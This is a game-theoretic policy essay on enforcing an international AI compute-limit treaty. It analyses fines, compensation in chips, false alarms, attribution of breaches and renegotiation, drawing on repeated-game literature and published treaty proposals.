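Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, combine a fine with a reserve penalty. In each round of their model, the players first make any payments they owe, and then each chooses how to act. A player that cheats owes the other a fine at the start of the next round, and once it pays, both immediately resume cooperating. If it does not pay, one round of punishment follows, after which it owes a reduced fine.

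With Gan's payoffs and δ = 0.9, the fine must be at least 0.78 to deter a breach, because the violator gains 0.7 now and pays a round later. A fine of 2.11 would also compensate the victim for the 1.9 it lost during the breach. The violator would pay at most 15, the whole value of the agreement to it, so the fine can be much larger than deterrence requires before the violator would rather leave.

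Suppose the treaty sets a fine of 2.11 and punishes refusal to pay with one round of one-sided advance. The violator loses 1.9 in that round, which leaves 0.21 of the fine. Because it pays this remainder a round late, it owes 0.21/0.9, or about 0.23. The violator loses as much by refusing as by paying immediately, and a slightly larger remainder would make refusal strictly worse.

Goldlücke and Kranz prove that for two players who can observe each other's actions, a simple scheme of this kind does as well as any more complicated one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation requires the same minimum discount factor with payments as with the threat of a permanent race (0.32 here), so the scheme does not make restraint possible between less patient states. Payments can sustain cooperation at that minimum without a random draw to adjust the length of the penance, because a fine can be any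 size.

Payments make a bigger difference in other games. Goldlücke and Kranz take an example from the economist Dilip Abreu, in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. Without payments, the firms can keep output low only if their discount factor is at least 4/7, but with payments 1/3 is enough.

Payments can also settle how the two sides share the gains from an agreement. A state with more bargaining power could take its larger share as a payment at signing and still accept an equal limit on compute. This would avoid the unequal compute limits that make a breach hard to punish.

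### When the two sides can renegotiate

The two sides may be able to renegotiate the threat behind a fine, depending on when they can talk. Goldlücke and Kranz contrast two earlier papers. Levin (2003) studied repeated dealings between a principal and an agent, such as an employer and a worker, and in effect allowed renegotiation only before payments are due. Fong and Surti (2009) studied the prisoner's dilemma with payments and also allowed renegotiation after the payment stage, before the players act.

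If talks can happen only before payment, the possibility of renegotiation does no harm. At that point the plan is for the violator to pay and both states to return to the limit, which is worth a combined 50 to them. No other plan is worth more, so anything the violator gained from a waiver would be the victim's loss. The penalty for not paying could then be a race, even a long one, because by the time it was due the states could no longer negotiate to call it off.

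If the two states can also talk before they act, a violator that has missed its payment can propose skipping the punishment. If the punishment is a round of racing with nothing owed afterwards, each state again gains 1.5 by skipping it, so the temptation to forgive returns one step later.

A fine can remove the victim's incentive to forgive. If the violator owes at least 1.67 after the race, the victim gets at least 1.0 + 0.9 × (25 + 1.67), or about 25, by racing, which is no less than it would get by forgiving. Applied to Gan's payoffs, Goldlücke and Kranz's conditions allow racing to serve as the reserve penalty under weak renegotiation-proofness if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5 and the fines can be large enough. If the reserve penalty is one-sided advance instead, the fines work at any discount factor that can sustain restraint, down to 0.32.

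One-sided advance also passes a much stricter test. Goldlücke and Kranz call an equilibrium *strong perfect* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another subgame-perfect equilibrium, even one that would not itself survive renegotiation. The following totals, counted from the moment after a refusal, show why racing fails this test. They assume the violator still owes the largest fine it would pay.

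| What the states do in the next round | Violator | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10.0 | 37.0 |
| The violator holds back and the victim advances | 10.0 | 38.8 |
| Both hold back, on the terms best for the victim | 12.2 | 37.8 |

Both states will hold back only if the violator gets at least 12.2, because it could otherwise cheat at once, take 3.2 and then receive 9 (10 less 10 per cent). Both would therefore cancel a race in favour of immediate restraint. The victim would not cancel a one-sided advance, because it would lose 1.0 by doing so.

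Governments can renegotiate at any time, including between a missed payment and the response to it, so the penalty held in reserve should be one that would survive renegotiation, such as one-sided advance. Assets pledged beforehand would make it harder to refuse to pay, but they would need their own safeguards.

Combining a fine with the reserve penalty also helps a victim that is afraid to advance. A government that estimates the danger of a lone advance at 40% loses 0.3 by advancing alone for a round. But if the violator still owes it 0.33 afterwards, punishing the breach is as good for the government as forgiving it. For such a victim, the treaty could set a fine of 2.2 for the breach. A violator that refused to pay would hold back alone for a round and then owe the remaining 0.33.

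These results depend on assumptions that suit money better than chips. Goldlücke and Kranz assume that both players have enough money to pay any fine, value a unit of it equally, and have the same discount factor. Fong and Surti let the discount factors differ, which seems closer to the case of two governments with different political systems, but Goldlücke and Kranz find the resulting conditions complicated and hard to interpret.

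### How many chips restore the balance

Suppose the violator secretly uses 100,000 chips for six months, which is 50,000 chip-years of computing. To restore the balance, it has to transfer only half as much, or 25,000 chip-years, because each chip-year transferred takes one from the violator and gives one to the victim, which closes the gap by two. The victim could use 25,000 of the violator's chips for a year, for example, or 100,000 of them for three months.

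The table compares this with a larger transfer and with idling. Each entry shows chip-years relative to what the agreement allowed.

| | Violator | Victim | Violator's lead | Total above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the breach | +50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Violator transfers 25,000 | +25,000 | +25,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Violator transfers 50,000 | 0 | +50,000 | −50,000 | 50,000 |
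| Violator idles 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A transfer of 25,000 chip-years restores the balance but leaves the violator with half of its extra computing. It would not deter even a state that cared only about its position relative to its rival, because that state would be back where it started if caught and ahead if not. The transfer therefore has to exceed 25,000, and by more if monitors miss some breaches. If the violator instead idles 50,000 chip-years, it loses its whole gain and total computing returns to what the agreement allowed, but any danger the illicit work has already created remains.

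Chip-years also measure the harm imperfectly. The violator used its 50,000 for forbidden development, while a victim that stays within the limit can use the compensation only for permitted work, such as serving customers or safety research. The victim may therefore need considerably more than 25,000 to feel that it has caught up.

The value of a payment in chips also falls with time. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and keeps growing during a pause. A state that had the equivalent of 1 million chips at the time of the breach would have 4 million a year later, and its 100,000 illicit chips would fall from a tenth of its stock to a fortieth. A debt set in chips would have to grow by 300% a year to stay at a tenth of the stock.

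Fixing the debt as a share of quota would be simpler. In this example, the violator could give up a tenth of its quota for three months, regardless of when the penance takes place or how many chips the quota covers by then. This would again only restore the balance, and a penalty would have to be added.

Giving up even a large share of its computing power may slow the violator's research less than expected. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a state that gives up a tenth of its research compute slows down by only about 5%, and it would have to give up three quarters to halve its speed. Gan assumes this relationship for illustration, but if returns to computing power do diminish, compensation has to be larger than the share of compute that the violator misused.

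### What payment cannot undo

Compensation can offset computing power, but a breach may also produce a trained model. The violator can promise to delete it, but inspectors would find it very hard to prove that no copy remains. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards an agreement would have to control who runs AI systems as well as who trains them. Chip supply limits running a finished model less than it limits training one, so taking hardware from the violator after training would achieve less.

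Algorithmic knowledge is even harder to take back. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A violator that secretly found an improvement of that size would have to give up 86% of its chips to return to its earlier effective computing power. It could instead restore the balance by sharing the discovery, but then two states would have the knowledge the agreement was meant to keep anyone from developing.

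The more serious problem is a lead that ends the contest before any penance is due. Suppose that a breach has a probability q of giving the violator a permanent lead worth 3.2 in every later round, which is 32 in total. Otherwise the victim discovers the breach and the violator pays a fine F. A breach does not pay if

3.2 + 0.9 × [32q + (1 − q)(25 − F)] ≤ 25.

A fine of 2.11, which fully compensates the victim, deters the breach only if q is below about 15%. A fine of 15, the largest the violator would pay, raises that limit to about 65%. Above 65%, no penance works, because the violator expects never to have to serve it. A decisive lead in AI could be worth far more than 32, which would lower both limits.

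The victim therefore has to discover the breach early, and the time available may shrink. In Gan's example, a follower that starts to advance in secret 12 months into a pause catches up with the frozen leader after 8.6 months. A leader that discovers the breach ten months after it began is already behind. Gan adds that being overtaken need not be decisive. In one simulation, the follower passes a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first once it restarts. The victim might then have time to collect a payment, unless the violator's temporary lead had given it some way to avoid paying.

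The research organisation Forethought sees a similar danger in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which holds back software progress while computing power keeps growing. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, it estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and could take less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A penance measured in months of lost quota would then come far too late.

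Penance suits breaches that have not yet produced much, such as an undeclared data centre still under construction or a large training run in its early weeks. The violator can then shut the project down, and the compensation only has to offset a limited head start.

### What published proposals provide after a breach

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has the most detailed enforcement provisions. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. If the Executive Council finds a violation, the council may order more monitoring or tighter restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or, as a last resort, recommend "Protective Actions",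 which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities.

Extra monitoring and the loss of hardware could both serve as penance, but the draft sets no amount or duration for either. It also doesn't specify who would receive the hardware, and neither the article on disputes nor the one on Protective Actions awards the injured state anything. Sanctions could leave the injured state worse off than forgiving the breach would, since cutting off trade usually hurts both sides.

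The draft's Executive Council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. A finding of violation would presumably count as a decision, so either country could block a finding against itself, and with it the mild remedies, which are the ones that resemble penance. Protective Actions, the draft's harshest measures, do not need the Council's advance approval, so a victim facing a stubborn violator could still use them.

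An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It avoids that deadlock because its 15-member Executive Council can find a violation by majority vote. The draft's remedies are the same, and none of its articles provides for payment to an injured party.

This version does contain most of the provisions that a transfer of chips would require. Each state must register its large chip clusters within 120 days, giving their location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. It must announce any movement of AI chips at least 14 days ahead so that inspectors can watch, and may destroy chips only under supervision. A state that withdraws must give a year's notice and then either place all its large clusters under approved control outside its territory or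 make them permanently unusable. The drafters were evidently willing to ask states to give up chips, but not to give them to a victim as compensation.

Plan A relies on a different threat. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), one of the plan's six authors. According to a summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal, either with kill switches in the other's data centres or by attacking data centres built in third countries. For instance, the US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would cause no deaths and would be less likely to start a war.

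A published critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes the result as a stalemate in which either country can destroy the other's computing power only if it accepts the destruction of its own. It also criticizes the plan for having almost no procedure for making decisions. If the stalemate description is right, the threat has the same weakness as mutual racing, because carrying it out would badly hurt the victim too, although destroying the chips would at least reduce the danger from AI. If computing power had grown a hundredfold since the deal, each country would lose about 99% of what it had. The violator would know that a victim would hardly accept such a loss in response to one oversized training run.

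Like the MIRI drafts, Plan A would make plenty of assets available for a smaller payment. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, and owners would need permission to resell chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the regime would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. There would be about 65 tracked chips for every untracked one, so even a state that had used every hidden chip for a breach could repay the computing power many times over from its declared stock. The treaty could also make more limited use of the kill switches by letting the victim switch off a set share of the violator's chips for a set time. If the victim's own chips were not exposed to the same treatment, the threat would hurt only the violator.

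## Uncertain evidence, false alarms and the incentive to accuse

The calculations so far assume that a discovered breach has been proven. Monitors would more often find something that looks suspicious but could be a false alarm, such as chips missing from a data centre or an informant's account of a secret project. If the parties wait for proof, the violator's head start may be too large to undo by the time penance begins. If they act on suspicion, an innocent state will sometimes have to pay compensation, and the state that would receive it has an incentive to raise alarms.

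### How large the payment must be

Let q now be the chance of an alarm when a state breaches the limit, and p the chance of one when it complies. After an alarm, the suspect pays F to the other state in the next round, and both stay within the limit. A state that complies gets C now and expects to pay pF a round later. A state that breaches gets T now and expects to pay qF. A breach therefore does not pay if

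T − C ≤ δ(q − p)F.

Only the gap between q and p deters, because a state that complies also has to pay sometimes.

For q, we use the 0.32 chance of timely discovery from Gan's example. That example has no false findings, so we assume 5% for p. With δ = 0.9, the condition becomes 0.7 ≤ 0.9 × 0.27 × F, so F must be at least 2.9, compared with 0.78 under perfect monitoring. Missed breaches account for most of the difference, since they alone would raise the payment to 2.4.

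A payment of 2.9 is more than a state earns in a round of cooperation, but well below the 15 it would pay to keep the agreement. A larger payment could therefore deter a breach with much weaker evidence. With a payment of 15, q would need to exceed p by only about five percentage points. However, with p at 5%, an innocent government would then have a one-in-twenty chance each round of losing everything it hoped to gain from the treaty, and few governments would sign on those terms.

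### What a false alarm costs

A payment after a false alarm is unjust, but it transfers value between the states without destroying any. If both states are equally exposed to false alarms, each expects to receive as much as it pays, and the agreement is still worth 25 to each.

Racing in response to a false alarm lowers the pair's joint payoff from 5.0 to 2.0 in each round. One round of racing would also no longer be enough to deter a breach. If an alarm about either state starts a race of fixed length, the race must last at least three rounds to deter a breach at the values of q and p above. With three-round races, two innocent states would face an almost 10% chance in each round that a false alarm would start a race. They would spend about three rounds in every thirteen racing, and the agreement would be worth 22.1 to each instead of 25.

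One-sided advance falls in between. For each response, the table shows the mildest version that deters a breach and the two states' combined loss, before discounting, if the alarm is false.

| Response to an alarm | Mildest version that deters | Joint loss if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 2.9 | 0 |
| One-sided advance | 2 rounds | 2.4 |
| Mutual racing | 3 rounds | 9.0 |

The more often states comply with a treaty, the larger the share of its alarms that will be false. If each state breached the limit in one round out of a hundred, about 94% of alarms would concern a state that had complied. Both governments would know this, so if the prescribed response were a race, they would have even more reason to forgive than after a proven breach. Under penance, a state that is due a payment loses 2.9 by ignoring an alarm, however doubtful the alarm is. This incentive to respond is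 the main advantage of penance when evidence is uncertain, but it also means that a government will sometimes collect from a rival it believes to be innocent.

The response to an alarm also affects how sensitive the monitoring should be. Suppose a stricter standard of evidence lowers q from 0.32 to 0.20 and p from 0.05 to 0.01. The gap between them narrows from 27 percentage points to 19, so the payment must rise from 2.9 to 4.1, but an innocent state now pays once in a hundred rounds instead of once in twenty. If alarms lead to racing, the stricter standard is clearly better because it prevents most of the races set off by false alarms. If they lead to payments, the choice is closer. The looser standard keeps each payment smaller, but under the stricter one governments less often have to explain at home why they paid for something they did not do.

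### Accepting punishment after a mistake

An alarm can also be correct even if the government never meant to cheat. A company might train an oversized model without telling anyone, or an official might misread the rules. Game theorists have studied such errors for decades in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, each keeps punishing the other for the last punishment.

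Permanent retaliation does worse. In the second of Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies submitted by different people played one another, it came 52nd of 62 entries, the lowest place among the 39 that never defected first (Axelrod 2000, *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*). Those matches had no random errors, but some opponents defected occasionally to see whether they could do so unpunished, and permanent retaliation never cooperated with them again. Axelrod adds that a single misperception would also end cooperation for good.

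Contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids the feud by keeping track of who is in the wrong. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes the rule in terms of each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing without losing its own. A player using contrite tit for tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not. After a mistaken defection, the player at fault cooperates for a round while the other defects, which in the AI game means that the other advances alone for that round. Both then cooperate again.

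In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) added random errors to games among the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament. They found that generous tit for tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, was very effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit for tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

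Boerlijst and colleagues let strategies compete and mutate, with errors in one move out of a thousand. They ran 100 simulations that each began with a population of constant defectors. Contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it prevailed at the end of 79 simulations when the temptation to defect was high, and 71 when it was low.

In both studies, the errors occur when a player carries out its move. A false alarm is an error of perception, and contrite tit for tat handles those badly. Suppose the United States wrongly concludes that China has breached the limit. It advances for a round, believing this is a justified punishment. China knows that it complied, so it sees an unprovoked American breach and advances in the next round. The United States takes this for a second Chinese breach and advances again. They keep taking turns advancing, and with Gan's payoffs each averages 1.9 a round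 instead of 2.5.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that a strategy called Pavlov does recover from such errors. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. But it returns to cooperation through a round in which both players defect, which amounts to a short race. It also performed poorly in Wu and Axelrod's tournament.

The feud starts because the two players disagree about who is in the wrong. If both accept the same public verdict, even a mistaken one, the suspect does one penance and cooperation continues. A treaty therefore needs a procedure that settles who owes a penance, but the procedure can work even if it is sometimes wrong.

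### How costly an apology must be

If a state can restore its standing too easily, it will cheat and apologise repeatedly. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated this problem in a population of 100 players. They met in pairs for an average of ten rounds, and in each round a player could spend 1 point to give the other player 2. Before the first round, either player could spend 0.25 points to propose that both cooperate throughout. Anyone who broke such an agreement paid the other player 4 points, and the agreement ended. Players tended to copy those who earned more.

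Without apologies, the most successful players kept an agreement until it broke down, then defected for the rest of the game. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected save the agreement by paying the other player a fixed amount, and tested error rates of 1% and 10%. These apologies raised cooperation if the payment was more than 1, which is what a player saves by defecting, and worked best when it was between 1 and the penalty of 4. With payments below 1, players who defected and apologised in every round took over, and cooperation fell below its level without apologies. With much larger payments (above about 7 at the higher error rate), players went back to defecting for the rest of the game in revenge.

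The lower limit corresponds to the requirement that a penance exceed the violator's gain. In the simulation every defection is visible, so an apology payment slightly above the gain is enough. If monitors miss about two thirds of breaches and sometimes accuse the innocent, offsetting a gain of 0.7 takes a payment of 2.9, roughly four times as much. This lower limit does not depend on the assumption that players copy their more successful neighbours, which is doubtful for governments.

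A large payment may also show that the payer wants the relationship to continue. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, a psychological study of apology and compensation, gives the usual explanation that an offender who plans to cheat again gains too little from forgiveness to justify a large payment, while one who values the relationship recovers the cost over time. Such a payment would reassure a victim about the suspect's future conduct but would not reveal whether the suspect had cheated, since an innocent state that valued the agreement might also pay.

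### Why the evidence must show who cheated

A payment has to go from the violator to the victim, so the alarm must show which state broke the limit. Suppose it shows only that someone did, and the treaty responds with a payment of x from state A to state B. To deter A, x has to satisfy δ(q − p)x ≥ 0.7. B gains what A pays, so the payment encourages B to cheat by as much as it discourages A. Deterring B would therefore require −δ(q − p)x ≥ 0.7, and no x satisfies both conditions.

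Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, analyse this problem for repeated games in general. The players in their model cannot see one another's actions, only a public signal that those actions influence. If the signals statistically reveal each player's deviations and distinguish them from the other players' deviations, sufficiently patient players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. A suspected player can then lose future payoffs that the other gains, so deterrence wastes almost nothing. This transfer can take the form of better or worse treatment in later rounds instead of money. If the signals do not distinguish the players' deviations, deterring both players may require a punishment that hurts both, and then the temptation to forgive returns.

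Attribution can also be wrong. Suppose that a breach raises the chance of an alarm by 27 percentage points, as before, and that the alarm points to the actual violator with probability r and to the victim otherwise. If neither state has cheated, it is equally likely to point to either. Cheating then makes a state more likely to pay but also more likely to be paid, and the minimum payment becomes 2.9/(2r − 1). This is 3.6 if r is 90% and 5.8 if r is 75%. Below about 60%, it exceeds 15, and no payment the states would make can deter a breach.

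How well an alarm identifies the violator depends on the monitoring method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey monitoring methods, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to evade them. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their own location, which distant servers would check by timing the chips' replies. Each data centre's operator would record what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run part of the work on hardware that both sides trust to confirm the record was accurate.

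An anomaly found in this way concerns a registered site with a known operator. If 500 chips are missing, or a re-run does not match the record, the operator may have an innocent explanation, and there is little doubt about which country has to provide it. Some uncertainty would remain, because Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. A Chinese firm may also rent an American company's data centre in a third country, so the treaty would have to state in advance which government answers for such a site.

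An unexplained jump in capability is much harder to attribute. Suppose a Chinese system suddenly performs better than the limit should allow. China may have trained it in secret, or its researchers may have found a more efficient method that the treaty permits. It is also possible that the United States carried out the forbidden training and Chinese spies stole the result, in which case the accuser is the violator. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the weaker state's progress at first comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That share is a model output, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a surprising advance by the weaker state could easily originate in a breach by the leader.

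The discovery of an undeclared data centre falls between these cases. Serial numbers might identify the first buyer of the chips, but smugglers may have resold them several times. Scher and Thiergart also expect a violator to spread a secret training run over many small sites, each of which might look like a private company's business. They think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective. A good witness can say who ordered a project and why, but a rival can bribe or invent a witness.

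### The recipient's interest in an alarm

If the punishment for a breach is a race, a false accusation harms the accuser, which loses 1.5 in every round of racing. A government that makes the charge therefore presumably believes it. Under a payment scheme, the accuser gains 2.9 if it persuades others, which is more than it earns in a round of cooperation. The payment removes the victim's temptation to forgive a breach, but it also rewards a state for claiming to be a victim.

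One-sided advance creates a stronger temptation to accuse. A government that already wanted to exceed the limit could do so lawfully by getting its rival declared a violator, and it would keep whatever it built.

Fabrication also weakens deterrence. Suppose an accuser fabricates an alarm in a fraction f of the rounds in which there would otherwise be none, whether or not its rival has cheated. The gap between q and p is then multiplied by 1 − f, and the minimum payment rises to 2.9/(1 − f). If f is one half, the payment has to double to 5.8, which makes fabrication twice as profitable. The minimum payment grows without limit as f approaches 1, and at f = 1 no payment is large enough, because a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has no reason to comply.

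A government could profit from an accusation without fabricating evidence. If the payment depends on the size of the breach, the accuser will prefer the highest plausible estimate of how many chips its rival used. It might also wait to report a small violation, hoping the violation will grow. It could even withhold intelligence that would clear the suspect. This would be hard to detect, and the government could easily justify it as protecting its sources.

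### Ways to discourage false accusations

The most direct safeguard is to let a neutral body decide whether a breach took place. The accuser should not be able to control its findings, but the body would not need to be infallible. The two-member Executive Council in the MIRI draft would not be neutral, since one member would be the accuser and the other the suspect. A neutral body would also provide the shared verdict that prevents a feud.

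It would need time and evidence, though. Intelligence agencies may refuse to show it their best material. It would then miss some breaches that the victim knows about, and q would fall. Delay can also shorten the period in which cooperation is possible. In Gan's main example, that period is the first 18.9 months of a pause if a state can respond to a finding at once, 14.8 months if responding takes a month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. Gan's calculation concerns the threat to restart a race, but a long investigation would presumably also give a violator time to escape a penance.

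A neutral body could also carry out the punishment. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) present a model in which developers can promise each other to work safely and face a sanction if they break the promise. In one version, the compliant developer slows the violator down but loses speed itself. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes the sanction without slowing the compliant developer. They conclude that voluntary promises backed by either kind of sanction lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race case they consider. An outside enforcer would neither lose by punishing nor gain from an accusation. However, no institution today could slow down an American or Chinese AI program against that country's government's will.

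If no such enforcer exists, the treaty can still keep the payment from going to the accuser by having the suspect pay into an international fund or destroy chips of equal value. The accuser would then stay at 2.5 and gain nothing directly from a false charge, although it might still welcome the damage to its rival.

This loses some of the advantage of payments, because the victim of a real breach gets no compensation and a false alarm again leaves the two states worse off, in this case by 2.9. With false alarms in 5% of rounds, the agreement would be worth 23.7 to each state, compared with 25 if the payment went to the other side and 22.1 if alarms led to races.

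Denying the accuser the money also gives the two states a reason to settle in private. Suppose the accuser receives a third of the 2.9 and the rest goes to a fund. If the accuser drops the charge, the suspect saves 2.9 and the accuser forgoes about 1.0, so any secret payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Destroying the money instead leaves even more room for a deal, since the accuser would accept almost any payment. The accuser could then make a false charge just to be paid for withdrawing it, which would restore the incentive the rule was meant to remove. A treaty can counter this by forbidding withdrawal once the neutral body has received a charge, but it cannot easily stop a government from asking for money before it files one.

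The last option is to punish accusations that fail. Suppose a state must pay G to the suspect if the neutral body rejects its charge, and a fabricated charge has a 25% chance of success. Fabrication stops being profitable if G is at least 0.96, because the accuser then expects to lose at least as much as it wins. If a charge based on a real breach succeeds 60% of the time, a genuine victim will still make the charge as long as G is below 4.3. A wide range of penalties would therefore deter fabricated charges without deterring genuine ones.

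This range depends on how well the neutral body can tell real charges from fabricated ones. If real charges succeed only 40% of the time, the upper limit falls to 1.9, and if they succeed no more often than fabricated ones, no penalty works. Even a well-chosen G deters some victims from reporting. With G at 1.5, a state will report a breach only if it thinks its chance of success is above 34%, so violators who leave little evidence become safer. A penalty paid to the suspect also gives states a reason to stage suspicious but lawful activity to provoke a charge they know will fail.

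Each of these safeguards weakens either deterrence or compensation, so it seems sensible to use them only where the evidence leaves room for manipulation. For anomalies at declared sites, where both states see the same inspection records, the treaty could require payment to the victim almost automatically. An accusation based on one side's intelligence could first lead to an inspection at the accuser's expense, with compensation due only if the inspectors confirmed a breach. This would take longer, and it would protect the accuser only if the suspect let the inspectors in.

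## Whether a suspected cheater would accept

A treaty can require a suspect to pay or to admit inspectors, but the suspect will comply only if it expects refusing to leave it worse off.

Suppose that the suspect must pay F immediately after an alarm. If it refuses, both states race for one round, and the victim then repeats the demand. Paying now leaves the suspect with 25 − F in total. Refusing once and paying a round later leaves it with 1.0 + 0.9 × (25 − F). It does better to pay now if

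F ≤ (C − R)/(1 − δ).

With Gan's payoffs and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.5/0.1, or 15. The payment of 2.9 that deters a breach under imperfect monitoring is less than a fifth of that.

This condition is the same whether or not the suspect cheated. An innocent state loses 1.5 in each round of racing, just as a guilty one does, so it would pay up to the same amount to restore the agreement. A government that believes its rival will race until it gets the money should therefore pay even for a breach it didn't commit.

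### What guilt changes

A guilty state may be willing to pay less compensation than an innocent one, because its hidden program can give it a head start in a race. In Gan's race, states that start equal each expect half of the strategic control. If a head start raises the violator's expected share to two thirds, a round of racing is worth 1.4 to it instead of 1.0, and the most it would pay falls from 15 to 11. Even a violator certain to win every race would pay up to 3.0, because racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe whoever leads.

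The head start has a larger effect on the victim's willingness to carry out the threat. A victim that expects only a third of the control gets 0.6 from a round of racing, which is no more than it gets by standing still while its rival advances. With any smaller share it would rather not race, so the violator can refuse the penance without fearing a race. An innocent suspect has no head start, so the threat to race is more credible against it than against a violator.

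Inspection works the other way round, since a guilty state loses more from it than an innocent one. Suppose the treaty lets a suspect either pay 2.9 at once or admit inspectors and pay 6 if they confirm a breach. Suppose also that an inspection exposes secrets worth 1.0 to any state and would uncover a hidden program 80% of the time. An innocent state then chooses inspection and loses 1.0. A guilty state would expect to lose 5.8 from inspection, so it pays the 2.9. The choice distinguishes guilty states from innocent ones without anyone having to prove anything, but only if the innocent state's secrets are worth less than the immediate payment.

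### Who gives in first

The ceiling of 15 depends on the victim racing until the suspect compensates it. Racing hurts the victim too, so it may prefer to drop the demand. The table shows how both fare if F is 2.9 and one of them gives in after a certain number of rounds.

| Rounds of racing | Victim, if the suspect then pays | Suspect, if the victim then forgives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
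| 1 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 22.15 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 20.9 |

The victim can always get 25 by forgiving at once, so holding out is worthwhile if the suspect compensates it after one round, but not after two. The suspect can always get 22.1 by compensating the victim at once. It gains 1.4 by refusing if it expects forgiveness after one round, is about indifferent if it expects forgiveness after two, and compensates the victim if it expects the victim to hold out for three.

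A larger payment makes the victim willing to race for longer, but it adds even more to the length of race needed to make the suspect pay. At F = 5.6, the victim would race for up to three rounds to get the money, while the suspect would pay only if it expected at least five. In general, racing for n rounds is worthwhile for the victim if δⁿ ≥ 15/(15 + F), and n rounds are enough to make the suspect pay if δⁿ ≤ (15 − F)/15. The second fraction is always smaller, so a race long enough to make the suspect pay is always longer than the victim is willing to run.

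The victim can still win. It decides each round whether to keep racing, and it can't recover the rounds it has already spent. If it expects compensation after one more round, it will race for one more round, however many it has raced before. A suspect that understands this compensates the victim immediately. If both instead expect the victim to give up and forgive the suspect, the suspect refuses and the victim does give up. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and we can't tell from the payoffs which one two governments would hold. As a rough guide, the victim should race for another round if it thinks the chance of compensation after that round is at least 57%, and the suspect should refuse for a round if it thinks the chance of forgiveness after that round is at least 46%.

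Penance therefore shifts the victim's temptation to forgive from the breach to the suspected cheater's refusal, when the victim has to race to get its compensation and starts to wonder whether 2.9 is worth the trouble.

The two sides may also settle for less compensation. A suspect that expects forgiveness after one round of racing would pay up to 1.5 to avoid that round, and a victim close to giving up might accept that amount. But 1.5 is about half of what deterrence requires, so a violator that expects to settle for that amount will breach the limit.

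The victim is in a stronger position if the suspect refuses to compensate it but stays within the limit. The victim can then advance alone, which benefits it more than cooperation would, so it is in no hurry to settle. The situation is more difficult if the suspect also refuses to stay within the limit.

Critics of arms control think that the victim usually gives in, at least if it is a democracy. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, claims that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the older example of the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew about Germany's violations and lacked the political will to respond. These writers oppose AI arms control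 and pick the cases that suit them, but a Chinese official who read them would have some grounds for putting the chance of forgiveness above 46%.

### When an offer of leniency backfires

One way to keep the victim from giving in comes from Safronov and Strulovici's model, in which an offer to forgive can count against whoever makes it. Under such a rule, a suspect that asked for a payment to be waived would owe more. The victim would then do better to reject the request than to grant it, so the suspect would not ask. This seems workable, since creditors do something similar when they charge for late payment. Deterring the victim from offering leniency is harder. The suspect would have to gain more by turning down forgiveness than by accepting it, for instance because the victim would forfeit its claim and owe a penance of its own. It is hard to imagine a government insisting on that in the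 middle of a race.

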